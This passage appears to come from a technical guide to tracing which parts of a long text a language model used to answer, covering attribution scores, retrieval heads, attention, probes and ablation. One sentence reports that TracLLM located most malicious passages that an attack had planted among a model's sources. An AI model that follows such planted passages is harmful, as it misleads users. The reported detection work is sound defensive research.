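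*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the K most influential passages by repeated halving. It divides the text into groups, scores each group as a whole, keeps the best K groups and splits each of them in two. It repeats this until each group contains a single passage. If the archive text starts as four groups of 250 sentences and K is 2, the search takes nine rounds and about 36 group scores.

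TracLLM can score the groups by leave-one-out, by isolation or by the Shapley value. The Shapley value of a passage is the average change in the answer's probability when that passage is added, taken over every order in which the passages could be added to an empty text. The number of orders is enormous, so programs normally sample some of them. Wang and colleagues average only the largest changes, such as the top 20%, because a passage may matter only when certain others are already present. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" helps to show that Alice is taller than Charlie only if the text also says that Bob is taller than Charlie.

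Testing a model that reasons before it answers takes an extra step. If the model first writes "Sentence 412 names Mara" and then answers, the answer may depend only on the model's own words, so deleting the needle while keeping those words may have no effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." An attribution method may credit the text with the first statement but not the second, although the age follows from the year. A tester should therefore trace the model's first mention of the needle's content back to the text, or trace the answer to the reasoning and then the reasoning to the text, as AT2 allows.

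### How accurate are the scores?

Researchers usually evaluate attribution methods by checking whether they predict the effects of further deletions. The top-k log-probability drop measures what happens when the k highest-scoring passages disappear together:

top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k, Q)

A larger drop means that the method found more influential passages. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores at once. The tester makes random deletions, adds up the scores of the passages that remain in each version, and compares these sums with the actual probabilities of the answer:

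LDS = rank correlation(sums of scores, actual probabilities)

An LDS of 1 means that the scores rank all the versions correctly, and 0 means that they are no better than chance.

Even a perfect method may get an LDS below 1 on a needle test. Suppose a method scores only the needle above zero, and no other sentence has more than a tiny effect. The method then separates the versions with the needle from those without it, but ranks all the versions within each group equally. If half the versions contain the needle, the LDS is about 0.87.

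In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested several methods on HotpotQA with three models. The table gives the range of their LDS results and the number of forward passes each method would need for the archive text and for a text of 50,000 sentences, or a million tokens. The pass counts are calculated from the methods' designs, assuming ten sentences per paragraph for AttriBoT, leave-one-out scoring and K = 2 for TracLLM, and logarithmic growth for ContextCite.

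| Method | Passes, 20,000 tokens | Passes, 1 million tokens | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 | 50,001 | – |
| AttriBoT, hierarchy only | About 100 | About 5,000 | 0.75–0.85 |
| TracLLM | About 36 | About 60 | 0.71–0.81 |
| ContextCite | 32, on half the text | About 50, on half the text | 0.77–0.87 |
| AT2, after training | Less than 1 | Less than 1 | – |

ContextCite has the best LDS for all three models, but the LDS favours it because it uses random deletions like those ContextCite learns its weights from. Trinh and colleagues note this and add that the top-1 drop favours leave-one-out methods in the same way.

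In one puzzling top-1 result, for Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, the average drop was 41.7 for ContextCite's top passage and 23.3 for AttriBoT's. Exact leave-one-out, which AttriBoT approximates, picks the passage with the largest drop by definition, so no other method can beat it on the same answers and passages. Either the approximation was poor for this model or the two methods weren't compared under the same conditions. For Qwen3 8B the order was reversed, with 92.2 for AttriBoT and 45.2 for ContextCite.

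There is less evidence about accuracy in very long texts. The tests of ContextCite, AttriBoT and AT2 mostly used encyclopaedia articles, news stories and research papers. Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM for longer inputs and report that it outperformed ContextCite on them. In one test, TracLLM found 89% of the malicious passages that an attack had planted among a model's sources. Counting passes also underestimates the computation needed at a million tokens, because each pass takes at least 50 times as much work as one over 20,000 tokens.

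### When two passages contain the answer

All methods that delete one passage at a time have trouble with repeated information. Suppose the archive text contains two copies of the needle and the model gives "Mara" these probabilities.

| Copies left in the text | Probability of "Mara" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| Either one | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Leave-one-out gives each copy a score of ln(0.95 / 0.94), or about 0.01 nats. Deleting both copies lowers the log-probability by ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94 nats, so the two scores add up to less than 1% of the joint effect. In a text with a thousand sentences, random fluctuations could easily push both copies out of the top ranks.

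Isolation gives the right result here, because adding one copy to an otherwise empty text raises the log-probability by about 2.93 nats, assuming the other sentences make no difference. The Shapley value divides the credit equally between the copies. Whichever copy is added first contributes 2.93 nats and the other contributes 0.01, so each gets an average of 1.47.

ContextCite also handles two copies, because random deletion removes both in a quarter of the versions. Without the LASSO penalty, the best linear fit gives each copy a weight of 2.94 logits, and the two weights add up to the full change in the logit. But the fit is poor, predicting a probability of about 0.80 instead of 0.94 when one copy is left, because a straight line can't represent the fact that the second copy adds almost nothing.

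With ten copies, ContextCite would probably fail too. All ten are removed together in only one of 1,024 versions on average, so a set of 32 has about a 3% chance of including such a version. Otherwise, every version contains at least one copy, and the results give no evidence that any of the copies matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many passages contain the same information, and suggest holding back a few random versions to check the fit. That check could also miss the problem here, because the held-back versions would almost always contain a copy too.

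Leave-one-out makes the opposite error when the answer needs two passages. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05 when either one is missing, each gets 2.94 nats, and the scores add up to twice the joint effect. Isolation would give both a score near zero, since neither is enough alone. Wang and colleagues deal with these opposite failures by taking the highest of several kinds of score for each passage.

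In a needle test, it is simpler to make sure only one passage contains the answer. In a real document, the tester can search for every passage that states or implies the answer, then delete them one at a time and all together. If only the joint deletion changes the model's answer, the model had more than one usable source, and the test can't show which one it used.

### When the model already knows the answer

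A model may also remember the answer from training, and the tester can't delete that memory. Suppose the needle states that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 with the needle and 0.97 without it. The needle's leave-one-out score is 0.02 nats. The score would be near zero if the model ignored the needle, but also if it copied the answer from the needle and could have relied on memory instead. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the passage, although a high score is still good evidence that the passage mattered.

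Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving models new knowledge through further training on a collection of cybersecurity texts. The training raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy without any context from 53.8% to 96.8%. Each question came with six passages, three from the training collection and three from material the model hadn't seen in this training. They compared the attribution scores before and after the training.

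Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to be lower after the training, as expected if memory was replacing the text. The ranking of the passages changed too. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56 across methods and models, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the rankings depend on what the model knows.

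But two random rankings of six passages would agree at about 0.33 on this scale. Some of the results are barely above that, so the rankings may have been mostly noise even before the training. Comparing the original model with one trained on unrelated texts would show how much of the change came from the new knowledge.

Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that contributes to the answer should keep its score even if the model has already learned the same facts. That makes sense for someone who wants to see the evidence for an answer. But the lower score is correct if the question is whether the answer depended on the passage, because the model could have answered without it. The same ambiguity affects SelfCite, a training method that uses removal scores to reward citations.

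The remedy they propose is a new way to evaluate attribution methods, not a new method. It counts correct answers instead of measuring log-probabilities, and it uses the model from before the training, which has to rely more on the text. The top k passages should be both sufficient and necessary:

U = (A_top − A_none) / (A_full − A_none)

I = (A_full − A_removed) / (A_full − A_none)

score = √(U · I)

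Here A is accuracy, measured with the top passages alone, with no text, with the full text, or with the top passages removed. For Qwen3 32B, TracLLM's top three passages had a U of 1.00 and an I of 0.44. On their own, they raised accuracy as much as the full text did, but removing them eliminated less than half of that gain, so the other passages must have contained some of the same information.

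Like Xia's ONCU, these ratios become unstable when the text adds little to accuracy. All 18 values of U and I that Trinh and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B with ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, allowing for rounding. That would happen if the text had led to only eight more correct answers, and a single question could then change a value by 0.125.

They also tried to use the attribution scores to tell which passages came from the training collection. The methods were right about half the time, no better than guessing. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the test included only questions the trained model could answer without any text, so it may not have needed the unseen passages either. An unseen passage that the model didn't need would get a low score, and therefore the wrong label, even if the attribution was perfect.

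For real facts, changing the answer in the passage is more informative than deleting it, because the text and the model's memory then support different answers. If we change "Canberra" to "Hobart" and the model answers "Hobart", it must have used the passage.

### Did the model use the passage's meaning?

A model that always picks the only name in the haystack answers "Jonas" after the swap, so it passes the swap test as well as the deletion and isolation tests. An accurate attribution method would also rank sentence 412 first for this model. None of these tests confirms that the model used the question to find the needle.

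To test that link, the tester can keep the name and change the part of the needle that the question asks about. If the archive key becomes the boiler key, the needle reads "The boiler key is kept by Mara" and no longer answers the question of who keeps the archive key. A model that relies on the question should now reply that the answer isn't in the text, while a model that picks the name because it looks out of place will still answer "Mara". The prompt has to allow the model to reply that the answer is missing, because even a careful reader might choose Mara if forced to name somebody.

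Attribution can also be used to score single words. A high score for "archive" would suggest that the model matched the needle to the question. But deleting that word leaves "The key is kept by Mara", which still seems to answer the question, so the score could be low even if the model did match the two. Changing the word to "boiler" is a stronger test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that ContextCite predicted the effects of deletions less well for words than for sentences, perhaps because words depend more on one another.

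Changing "archive" to "boiler" alters both the needle's wording and its meaning, so the tester also needs a version that keeps the meaning but drops the shared words, such as "Mara is responsible for unlocking the records room". A model that matches words will probably miss this version, and a model that picks the only name will answer "Mara" for both versions. If a model answers "Mara" for the reworded needle but not for the boiler needle, it probably found the sentence by its meaning.

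## Do attention patterns show where the answer came from?

Removal and swap tests require running the model again on an altered text. Attention weights come from the original run, so a tester can record which positions each attention head attended to while the model wrote "Mara". This requires access to the model's internal values, so the evidence comes from open-weight models, most with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

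A model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and most of them are not used for retrieval. The tester has to choose which ones to examine.

### Heads that copy the needle

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy the needle into the answer. A head copies a token if its highest attention weight falls on that token in the needle at the moment the model writes the same token. The head's retrieval score is

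retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copies / all needle tokens

Suppose the needle has ten tokens and the model repeats all of them. If a head's highest attention falls on the matching token for seven of the ten, its score is 7/10 = 0.7. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 needle tests, which combined three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

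In each model, only about 3% to 6% of the heads passed this threshold, and 45% to 73% never copied any of the needle. They then masked heads, which blocks their contribution to the model's calculations. When they masked the top 50 heads (about 5% of the total), every model scored below 50 out of 100 on a new set of needle tests. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. When Wu and colleagues masked only the strongest heads, the models typically reproduced part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park where one should eat it. When they masked more, the models made up an answer.

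Wu and colleagues also report that retrieval heads are active when a model finds the needle and mostly inactive when it makes something up. This follows partly from the definition, because a head can copy a needle token only if the model writes one. The more informative finding is that during made-up answers, these heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt. Heads often do this when nothing in the text is relevant to them, a pattern called an attention sink.

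The copying score suits tests in which the model repeats a long needle word for word. The answer in the archive item is one word, so a head that copied it perfectly would score only 0.1 on a ten-token needle. A head that helped the model find the sentence without copying from it would score zero.

### Attention from the question to the evidence

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score heads by their attention while the model reads the question, before it writes anything:

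QRscore = (1/|q|) Σ_t A(t)

Here |q| is the number of tokens in the question, and A(t) is the share of attention the head sends from question token t to the evidence. If two of six question tokens each send 50% of their attention to the evidence and the other four each send 10%, the score is (2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1) / 6, or about 0.23.

Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions about long chat histories to identify the highest-scoring heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which they call QRHeads. Only 8 of the top 32 QRHeads were also among the top 32 heads by the copying score, although two random sets of 32 would share one on average. Masking the QRHeads made the model fail almost completely on a needle test. Masking the copying heads did much less damage, possibly because other heads can take over the copying as long as the model has found the needle.

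The attention of QRHeads can also be used for search. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the passages of the chat histories by the attention each passage received from 16 QRHeads, the top ten contained 91.8% of the evidence. A similar method that used every head found 85.3%.

Some passages attract attention whatever the question is. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues run the model again with "N/A" in place of the question and subtract the attention each passage receives in that run. In the archive item, this would help reveal a model that relies on the odd name, because a conspicuous sentence would attract attention even without a question.

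### Does a fixed list of heads work?

An average over hundreds of tests can hide changes from one token to the next, so Lin, Li and colleagues applied the copying criterion to each token separately in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026). In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads copied at each step, but 238 copied at least once.

Lin and colleagues compared the active heads at each step with a fixed list of the 20 best heads overall, using the Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either). The similarity averaged 0.35 and fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to 100 heads. They conclude that even the longer list leaves out most of the active heads.

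A fixed list of 100 heads, a tenth of the model's total, covers nearly all of its copying, although most heads on the list are idle at any one step. If 13 heads are active and all of them are on the list, the Jaccard similarity is 13/100, or 0.13. The measured value was 0.124, so about 95% of the active heads must have been on the list. By the same reasoning, the list of 20 contained about two thirds of them.

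Lin and colleagues also ran the model once at each step to identify the active heads, masked them, and had the model write the token again. This damaged needle retrieval more than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list. Masking 20 active heads reduced accuracy from 100% to zero. A tester studying a particular answer should therefore identify the heads that were active while the model wrote it.

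The list of retrieval heads also depends on the detection method. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that the lists from two detection methods had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.22 for a Qwen model and 0.47 for an OLMo model. If the lists were equally long, they shared about 36% and 64% of their heads. Someone who claims that "the retrieval heads attended to the needle" needs to say how they chose the heads.

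### Why attention and influence can differ

Attention weights determine how much a head takes from each position, but the head's effect on the answer also depends on what information it takes and what later layers do with it. A head can attend to sentence 412 without helping the model write "Mara". It may pass on only that the sentence is about a key, or later layers may cancel what it adds.

The answer can also come from the needle even if the needle receives little attention when the model answers, because its content may already have spread to other positions. For example, an early head may copy "Mara" to the word "key" in the question, and a later head can then take the name from there. Even a head that gives the needle only a small share of its attention can have a large effect if its output strongly favours "Mara".

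Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, introduced a score, LOCOS, that takes account of what a head adds. Before it writes a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, also called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The contribution that position j makes through one head to the logit of the right answer y is

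φ_j = α_j · (u_y · W v_j)

Here α_j is the head's attention to position j and v_j is the value vector there. The matrix W converts that vector into what the head adds to the model's internal state, and u_y is the direction that raises the logit of y. In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, one head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", the right answer, while another head puts only 8% there and adds 1.3 to that logit.

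The head's overall score compares the needle with the rest of the text:

LOCOS = Σ_needle φ_j − (n / (N − n)) · Σ_rest φ_j

where n is the number of needle tokens and N is the number of tokens in the whole text. The result is an average over answer tokens, using only trials in which the model answered correctly.

To test the score, Gema and colleagues disabled the top heads by mean-ablation, replacing each head's query vector with an average from other trials so that its attention could no longer target anything specific. They used NoLiMa questions with texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and graded the answers with ROUGE-L, which compares each answer's wording with the reference answer. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all its heads working, and these are its scores with heads disabled.

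| Heads chosen by | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying score on ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |
| Attention to the needle against the rest | – | 0.148 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The last row uses the LOCOS formula with attention weights alone, so it doesn't measure what the heads add. Unlike the copying score, it doesn't require them to attend to the exact token that the model writes. For Qwen3-8B, this attention-only version accounts for about half of LOCOS's advantage over the copying score from ordinary needle tests. Across six models, LOCOS identified more important heads than the attention-only version in three, did about equally well in two, and did worse in Gemma-3-27B.

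Since LOCOS selects heads that raise the right answer's logit, disabling them might lower accuracy even if they had little to do with retrieval. But disabling them left the models' arithmetic and recall of known facts close to normal. It reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which Gema and colleagues hadn't used to choose the heads. Both results suggest that these heads help the model use the text.

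A head can have a high LOCOS score even when most of its support for the answer came from outside the needle. Suppose a head adds 1.3 to the logit from a ten-token needle and 3.0 from the other 3,000 tokens. Its score is 1.3 − 3.0 × 10/3,000, or 1.29, although the rest of the text contributed more than twice as much as the needle. The formula compares the needle with an average passage of the same length, which is useful for choosing heads. To trace a particular answer, the tester would need to compare the needle's contribution with the total from the rest of the text.

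LOCOS also counts only what a head adds directly to the logit, so it can miss heads that help the model find the needle and pass their results to later heads. On Qwen3-8B, only two of LOCOS's top ten heads also ranked in the top ten by activation patching, which measures the effects of internal states by copying them between runs.

Models that process images also have heads that attend to the right place without passing on information from it. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on questions about one image among several. It ranked their heads by how reliably they attended to the right image, and separately by how well a small trained program could identify that image from the head's output. The two top-100 lists shared only 35 to 47 heads, and disabling these shared heads affected the answers most consistently.

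### Attention in right and wrong answers

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, gave Llama 3.2 3B questions with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. They measured each head's attention to that document while the model wrote its answer, and called the heads with the highest averages contextual heads. The top head sent 29% of its attention to the relevant document when the model answered correctly and 11% when it answered wrongly. The model could answer all of these missed questions when given only the relevant document.

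Zhu and colleagues then changed a head's share of attention to the relevant document from π to π^τ and rescaled the rest to match. With τ = 0.1, for example, a share of 20% becomes 85%. Raising the share in the top 20 heads increased accuracy from 59% to 91.6%, above the 84.7% the model scored with only the relevant document. Lowering the share instead reduced accuracy to 32%, close to the 27.6% the model scored with only irrelevant documents.

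Lowering the attention of 20 of the model's 672 heads thus removed 86% of the benefit of having the relevant document. This is strong evidence that the model normally needs these heads to use the document. But the result is about averages, so some individual answers may still have come from memory.

Models can also attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models on the N-back task from psychology, in which the model reads a sequence of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. When the models missed a match, the heads that mattered most for the task had still attended to the right letter in 84% to 93% of cases.

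Gong also trained a classifier to read the answer from these heads' outputs. In 41% to 57% of the misses, the heads attended to the right letter but their outputs already pointed to the wrong answer. In another 27% to 43%, the outputs pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it. Sharpening the heads' attention hardly helped. Removing information about which other letters had appeared improved performance in 42 of 43 comparisons, which suggests that those letters interfered with the decision. The sequences had only 24 letters, so the results may not apply to long texts.

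*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes similar failures in models that process images. *MMLongCite* (2025) reports that high attention to the evidence was necessary but not sufficient for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer correctly. More attention can also accompany worse answers. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026), ten models answered questions about false claims, and all ten attended more to the claim, on average, when they answered wrongly.

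### Can a model locate the needle and still answer wrongly?

Attention weights show where a head takes information from. Researchers use probes to find out what information the model's internal vectors contain. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the needle's position, from a vector. As *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains, a linear probe is simple enough to read what the vector encodes without learning the task.

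Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, used linear probes on two retrieval tasks. In the first, the model received 100 key-value pairs of random identifiers and had to return the value for one of the keys. In the second, it received 30 documents and a question that one of them answered. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to predict which pair or document held the answer from the vector at the last token of the prompt.

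On the identifier task, the probe for the best layer was almost always right, even when the model gave a wrong value. On the document task, the best probe was consistently more accurate than the model's answers. Lu and colleagues call this pattern "know but don't tell".

The identifier result is strong evidence for the first link of the intended pathway, from the question to the needle. All 100 pairs look alike, so the vector can indicate the right one only if the model has matched the key in the question to the key in the text. In a haystack with one needle, a probe might succeed just because the needle stands out. To check for this, the tester could ask a different question about the same text and see whether the predicted position changes.

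The probe is more accurate than the model's answers partly because its task is easier. It only has to choose among 100 positions, while the model has to reproduce a long random identifier without an error. The model may find the right pair but copy the identifier incorrectly. On the document task, Lu and colleagues also found that the model answered correctly less often when the probe's accuracy peaked at a later layer. This may be because a model that finds the document late has few layers left in which to use it.

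A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also notes. In Gong's experiment, for example, a probe almost perfectly distinguished true matches from letters that recurred at the wrong distance, but the models barely distinguished them in their answers.

An unsuccessful probe doesn't show that the information is absent either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments on 72 combinations of task and model. In five of these combinations, internal vectors steered the model's output even though three decoding methods had failed to read the answer from those vectors.

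### Predicting retrieval failures

If attention to the needle reliably falls before a wrong answer, a tester could use it as a warning sign. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The needles were sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the needle when it stood alone, and measured their average attention to it, a*, in longer texts. The loss in each trial was

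Δ = log(p_short / p_long)

where p_short is the probability of the right code with the needle alone and p_long is its probability in the longer text.

Across 126,473 trials with texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, log(1/a*) explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in this loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the text's length explained only 2% to 8%. In texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention explained about a third of the variation in the two models tested.

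Most of this predictive power comes from contradictory texts. Liu filled some texts with sentences of the same form about randomly chosen nouns, so some of these sentences gave a different code for the river, leaving the question with no single right answer. In shorter texts with at least one rival code, accuracy was between 25% and 52%, roughly what random choice among two to four codes would give. In texts without a rival code, accuracy was at least 97%, and attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation in loss. Liu's measure may therefore mostly show which of several conflicting statements the model followed. That would help trace an answer, but it is different from predicting when a model will miss the only relevant passage.

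Liu did not alter the attention and describes the findings as predictive, not causal. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) offers a theory of how distractors compete with the evidence for attention. Its experiments didn't measure the competing attention scores directly, and one experiment had only ten trials per condition.

The same experiments cast doubt on a method of isolating the effect of length. Du and others had hidden irrelevant tokens from a model's attention while keeping the remaining tokens at their original positions, and found that accuracy still fell. When Liu did this in a retrieval test at 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 points, but it did not fall when the same irrelevant tokens were left visible. Hiding the tokens creates long gaps that did not occur in the model's training, so the gaps may have caused some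 of the losses that Du and others found.

In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) propose SinkProbe, a set of diagnostics for much longer texts. SinkProbe measures how much attention goes to the first token and how retrieval varies with the needle's depth. They set their criteria in advance. For example, a model counts as having solved the attention-sink problem if less than 5% of its attention goes to the first token at every length, and as not having solved it if the share exceeds 20% at any length.

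So far, Rizwan and colleagues have applied SinkProbe only to models with about a million parameters and texts of up to 768 tokens. Changing the training objective reduced attention to the first token from 31.6% to 4.9%, while retrieval accuracy stayed about the same, at 32.0% and 33.3%. They conclude that the attention sink wasn't helping retrieval. But picking a value from the text at random would score 25%, so neither version of the model had learned to retrieve much.

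A further problem is that these diagnostics may not cover every layer of a million-token model. In Kimi K3, which is advertised with a window of that size, 69 of the 93 layers compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Only the other 24 have ordinary attention weights to inspect. Information from the needle could reach the answer through the compressed state without appearing in those weights.

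### What can attention certify?

In the archive item, a tester could ask about the archive key and then about the boiler key without changing the text. If the QRHeads' attention moves from sentence 412 to the sentence about the boiler, the question is guiding the search. If it stays on sentence 412, that sentence probably attracts attention for some other reason, such as the unusual name in it. Attention to the needle is evidence for the first link of the intended pathway, and the evidence is much stronger if the attention changes with the question.

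Attention to the needle doesn't prove the second link, from the needle's content to the answer, because a model may attend to the needle and still answer from memory. LOCOS comes closer to measuring this link, but the swap test is simpler and more conclusive.

Attention is more useful for explaining failures. If the model answers wrongly and its QRHeads attended to another passage, it probably failed to find the needle. If they attended to the needle, the model more likely found the right text but failed to use it correctly. Low attention to the needle while the model writes its answer is weaker evidence of a failed search, because the model may already have moved the needle's content to another position. To check for this, the tester has to change the model's internal states and see whether the answer changes.

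## What can be learned by disabling or replacing parts of the model?

Researchers test whether an answer depends on a particular part of a model by disabling that part, or replacing its internal state with one from another run, and checking whether the answer changes.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes the contribution of a component, usually an attention head. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many other prompts.

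Mean ablation and zero ablation can give different results. Suppose a head adds 3.0 to some number in the model's internal state on an average prompt, and 3.4 when the needle contains the name Mara. Mean ablation replaces the 3.4 with 3.0, which removes only the 0.4 that depends on this needle. Zero ablation removes all 3.4, leaving later layers with a value that may never have occurred in training. A drop in accuracy after zero ablation may therefore result from this disruption rather than from the lost information.

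Activation patching starts with two runs. In the clean run, the archive text contains "The archive key is kept by Mara". In the corrupted run, that sentence has "Jonas" instead of "Mara" and everything else is the same. The tester saves the internal states of the clean run, then repeats the corrupted run and replaces one state, such as one attention head's output at the last token of the prompt, with the saved version. If the answer moves from "Jonas" towards "Mara", that state carried information about who keeps the key.

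A common way to measure the effect is to take the logit of "Mara" minus the logit of "Jonas" in each run and compute

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch. Recovery is then (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. In this example the model scores "Mara" higher once recovery passes 0.33, because the difference is then above zero. A patch can therefore change the answer while restoring just over a third of the difference, so counts of changed answers aren't directly comparable with recovery values.

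Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. The choice of the second run also determines which link of the intended pathway is tested. The Jonas run tests only the second link, so to test the first, the tester has to keep the text and change the question.

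### Masking retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues found that disabling a model's retrieval heads makes its needle scores collapse. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* reports a similar test on newer models, with a random five-character passphrase hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of old books. Zeroing all 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy from 100% to 0%, and zeroing all 58 in Qwen2.5-7B lowered it from 100% to 58%. In both models, zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did not change accuracy.

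The random-head control rules out the explanation that the model fails after losing any 87 heads. But the retrieval heads may also matter for other abilities, and a model that can no longer write sensible text will also score zero on a needle test. To check for this, the tester has to measure another ability after the same ablation.

The study includes such a check for a milder intervention. RoPE (rotary position embedding), a common way of encoding word order, rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some pairs rotate much more slowly than others. Zeroing the 16 slowest of the 128 numbers in 30 of OLMo-2's retrieval heads lowered accuracy to 88.5%, and zeroing the 32 slowest lowered it to 17.5%. Zeroing 32 random numbers left accuracy at 98%. Zeroing the 16 slowest hardly affected the model's predictions of ordinary text (perplexity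 rose by 0.9%) and had no effect when applied to other heads in the same layers. The damage was therefore fairly specific to retrieval in OLMo-2. It was less specific in Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy fell to 31% but perplexity also rose by 10%.

Disabling too few heads can make an important mechanism look irrelevant. Disabling 31% of Mistral-7B's retrieval heads lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Disabling 62% lowered it by 22.5 points, and disabling all of them lowered it by 69.

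A poor list of retrieval heads can also spoil the control. The first list for Mistral was based only on attention at the answer position. Intervening on the control heads should have made no difference, but accuracy was only 58.5%, probably because some retrieval heads were missing from the list and ended up in the control group. A second list was based on attention while the model wrote out the passphrase. With this list, accuracy collapsed completely when the intervention targeted the listed heads and stayed at 100% when it targeted the control heads.

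### Removing attention from hybrid models

Some hybrid models combine attention layers with state-space layers, which compress the earlier text as most of Kimi K3's layers do. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested three such hybrids: RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. When they zeroed every attention head, all three models scored 0% on needle tests of up to 4,096 tokens. Giving the models the text and question twice, a technique meant to help state-space layers, didn't restore retrieval.

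Jamba still retrieved almost perfectly with about 15% of its attention heads. With no attention heads, it scored about 42 points lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but only 6.6 points lower on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks. Removing the heads therefore hadn't ruined the model's general abilities.

Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends only on attention, with no contribution from the state-space layers. The experiment supports only the claim that attention is necessary. Removing the attention heads would also break retrieval if the state-space layers prepared information that the heads later retrieve.

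In a second experiment, Michalak and Abreu tested whether the needle's content had moved to other positions before the model answered. RecurrentGemma-2B normally scored 50.3%. Its score fell to 3.7% when they blocked attention to the needle only while the model was writing its answer, but rose to 63.0% when they blocked it only while the model was reading the prompt. This model evidently takes the content directly from the needle when it answers.

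The model scored highest, at 85.7%, when it could attend only to the needle while answering. That is higher than the unmodified model's score, so it shows what the model can do with help but gives little evidence of how it normally answers. Giving every needle token the same attention weight produced exactly the same scores as blocking the needle, under all five treatments of the prompt. Michalak and Abreu infer that the precise weights matter, but whether the two interventions really differed is worth checking.

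In other cases, the model first moves the content to another token. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe a two-step mechanism, which they illustrate with multiple-choice questions. A gather head condenses each answer option into the vector at the option's last token, and an aggregate head then compares these summaries and picks an option. If a model handles needles this way, blocking attention to the needle's own words at answer time could fail to cut off the needle's content, because that content may already be stored at the line break that follows.

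To test the mechanism, Bick and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two of those layers. The reduced model still scored 66% on MMLU, but it scored 24% without the gather head and 26% without the aggregate head, where guessing gives 25%. Its average on six tests that don't ask for a letter stayed at 39% throughout. So a score on MMLU, which is known as a test of knowledge, can depend on whether the model can find the right letter in the prompt. Losing one head may matter less in the complete model, where the other 31 heads in the same layer might take over.

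In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), the same three researchers ranked the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by disabling them one at a time on a key-value lookup task. They kept the ten most important, replaced the others with recurrent components and retrained the model. The retrained model solved 99% of the lookups, compared with 13% for a version that kept no attention heads. Ten heads can therefore be enough for this kind of retrieval, although the retraining means we can't conclude that the original model relied on only those ten.

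### Testing a pathway link by link

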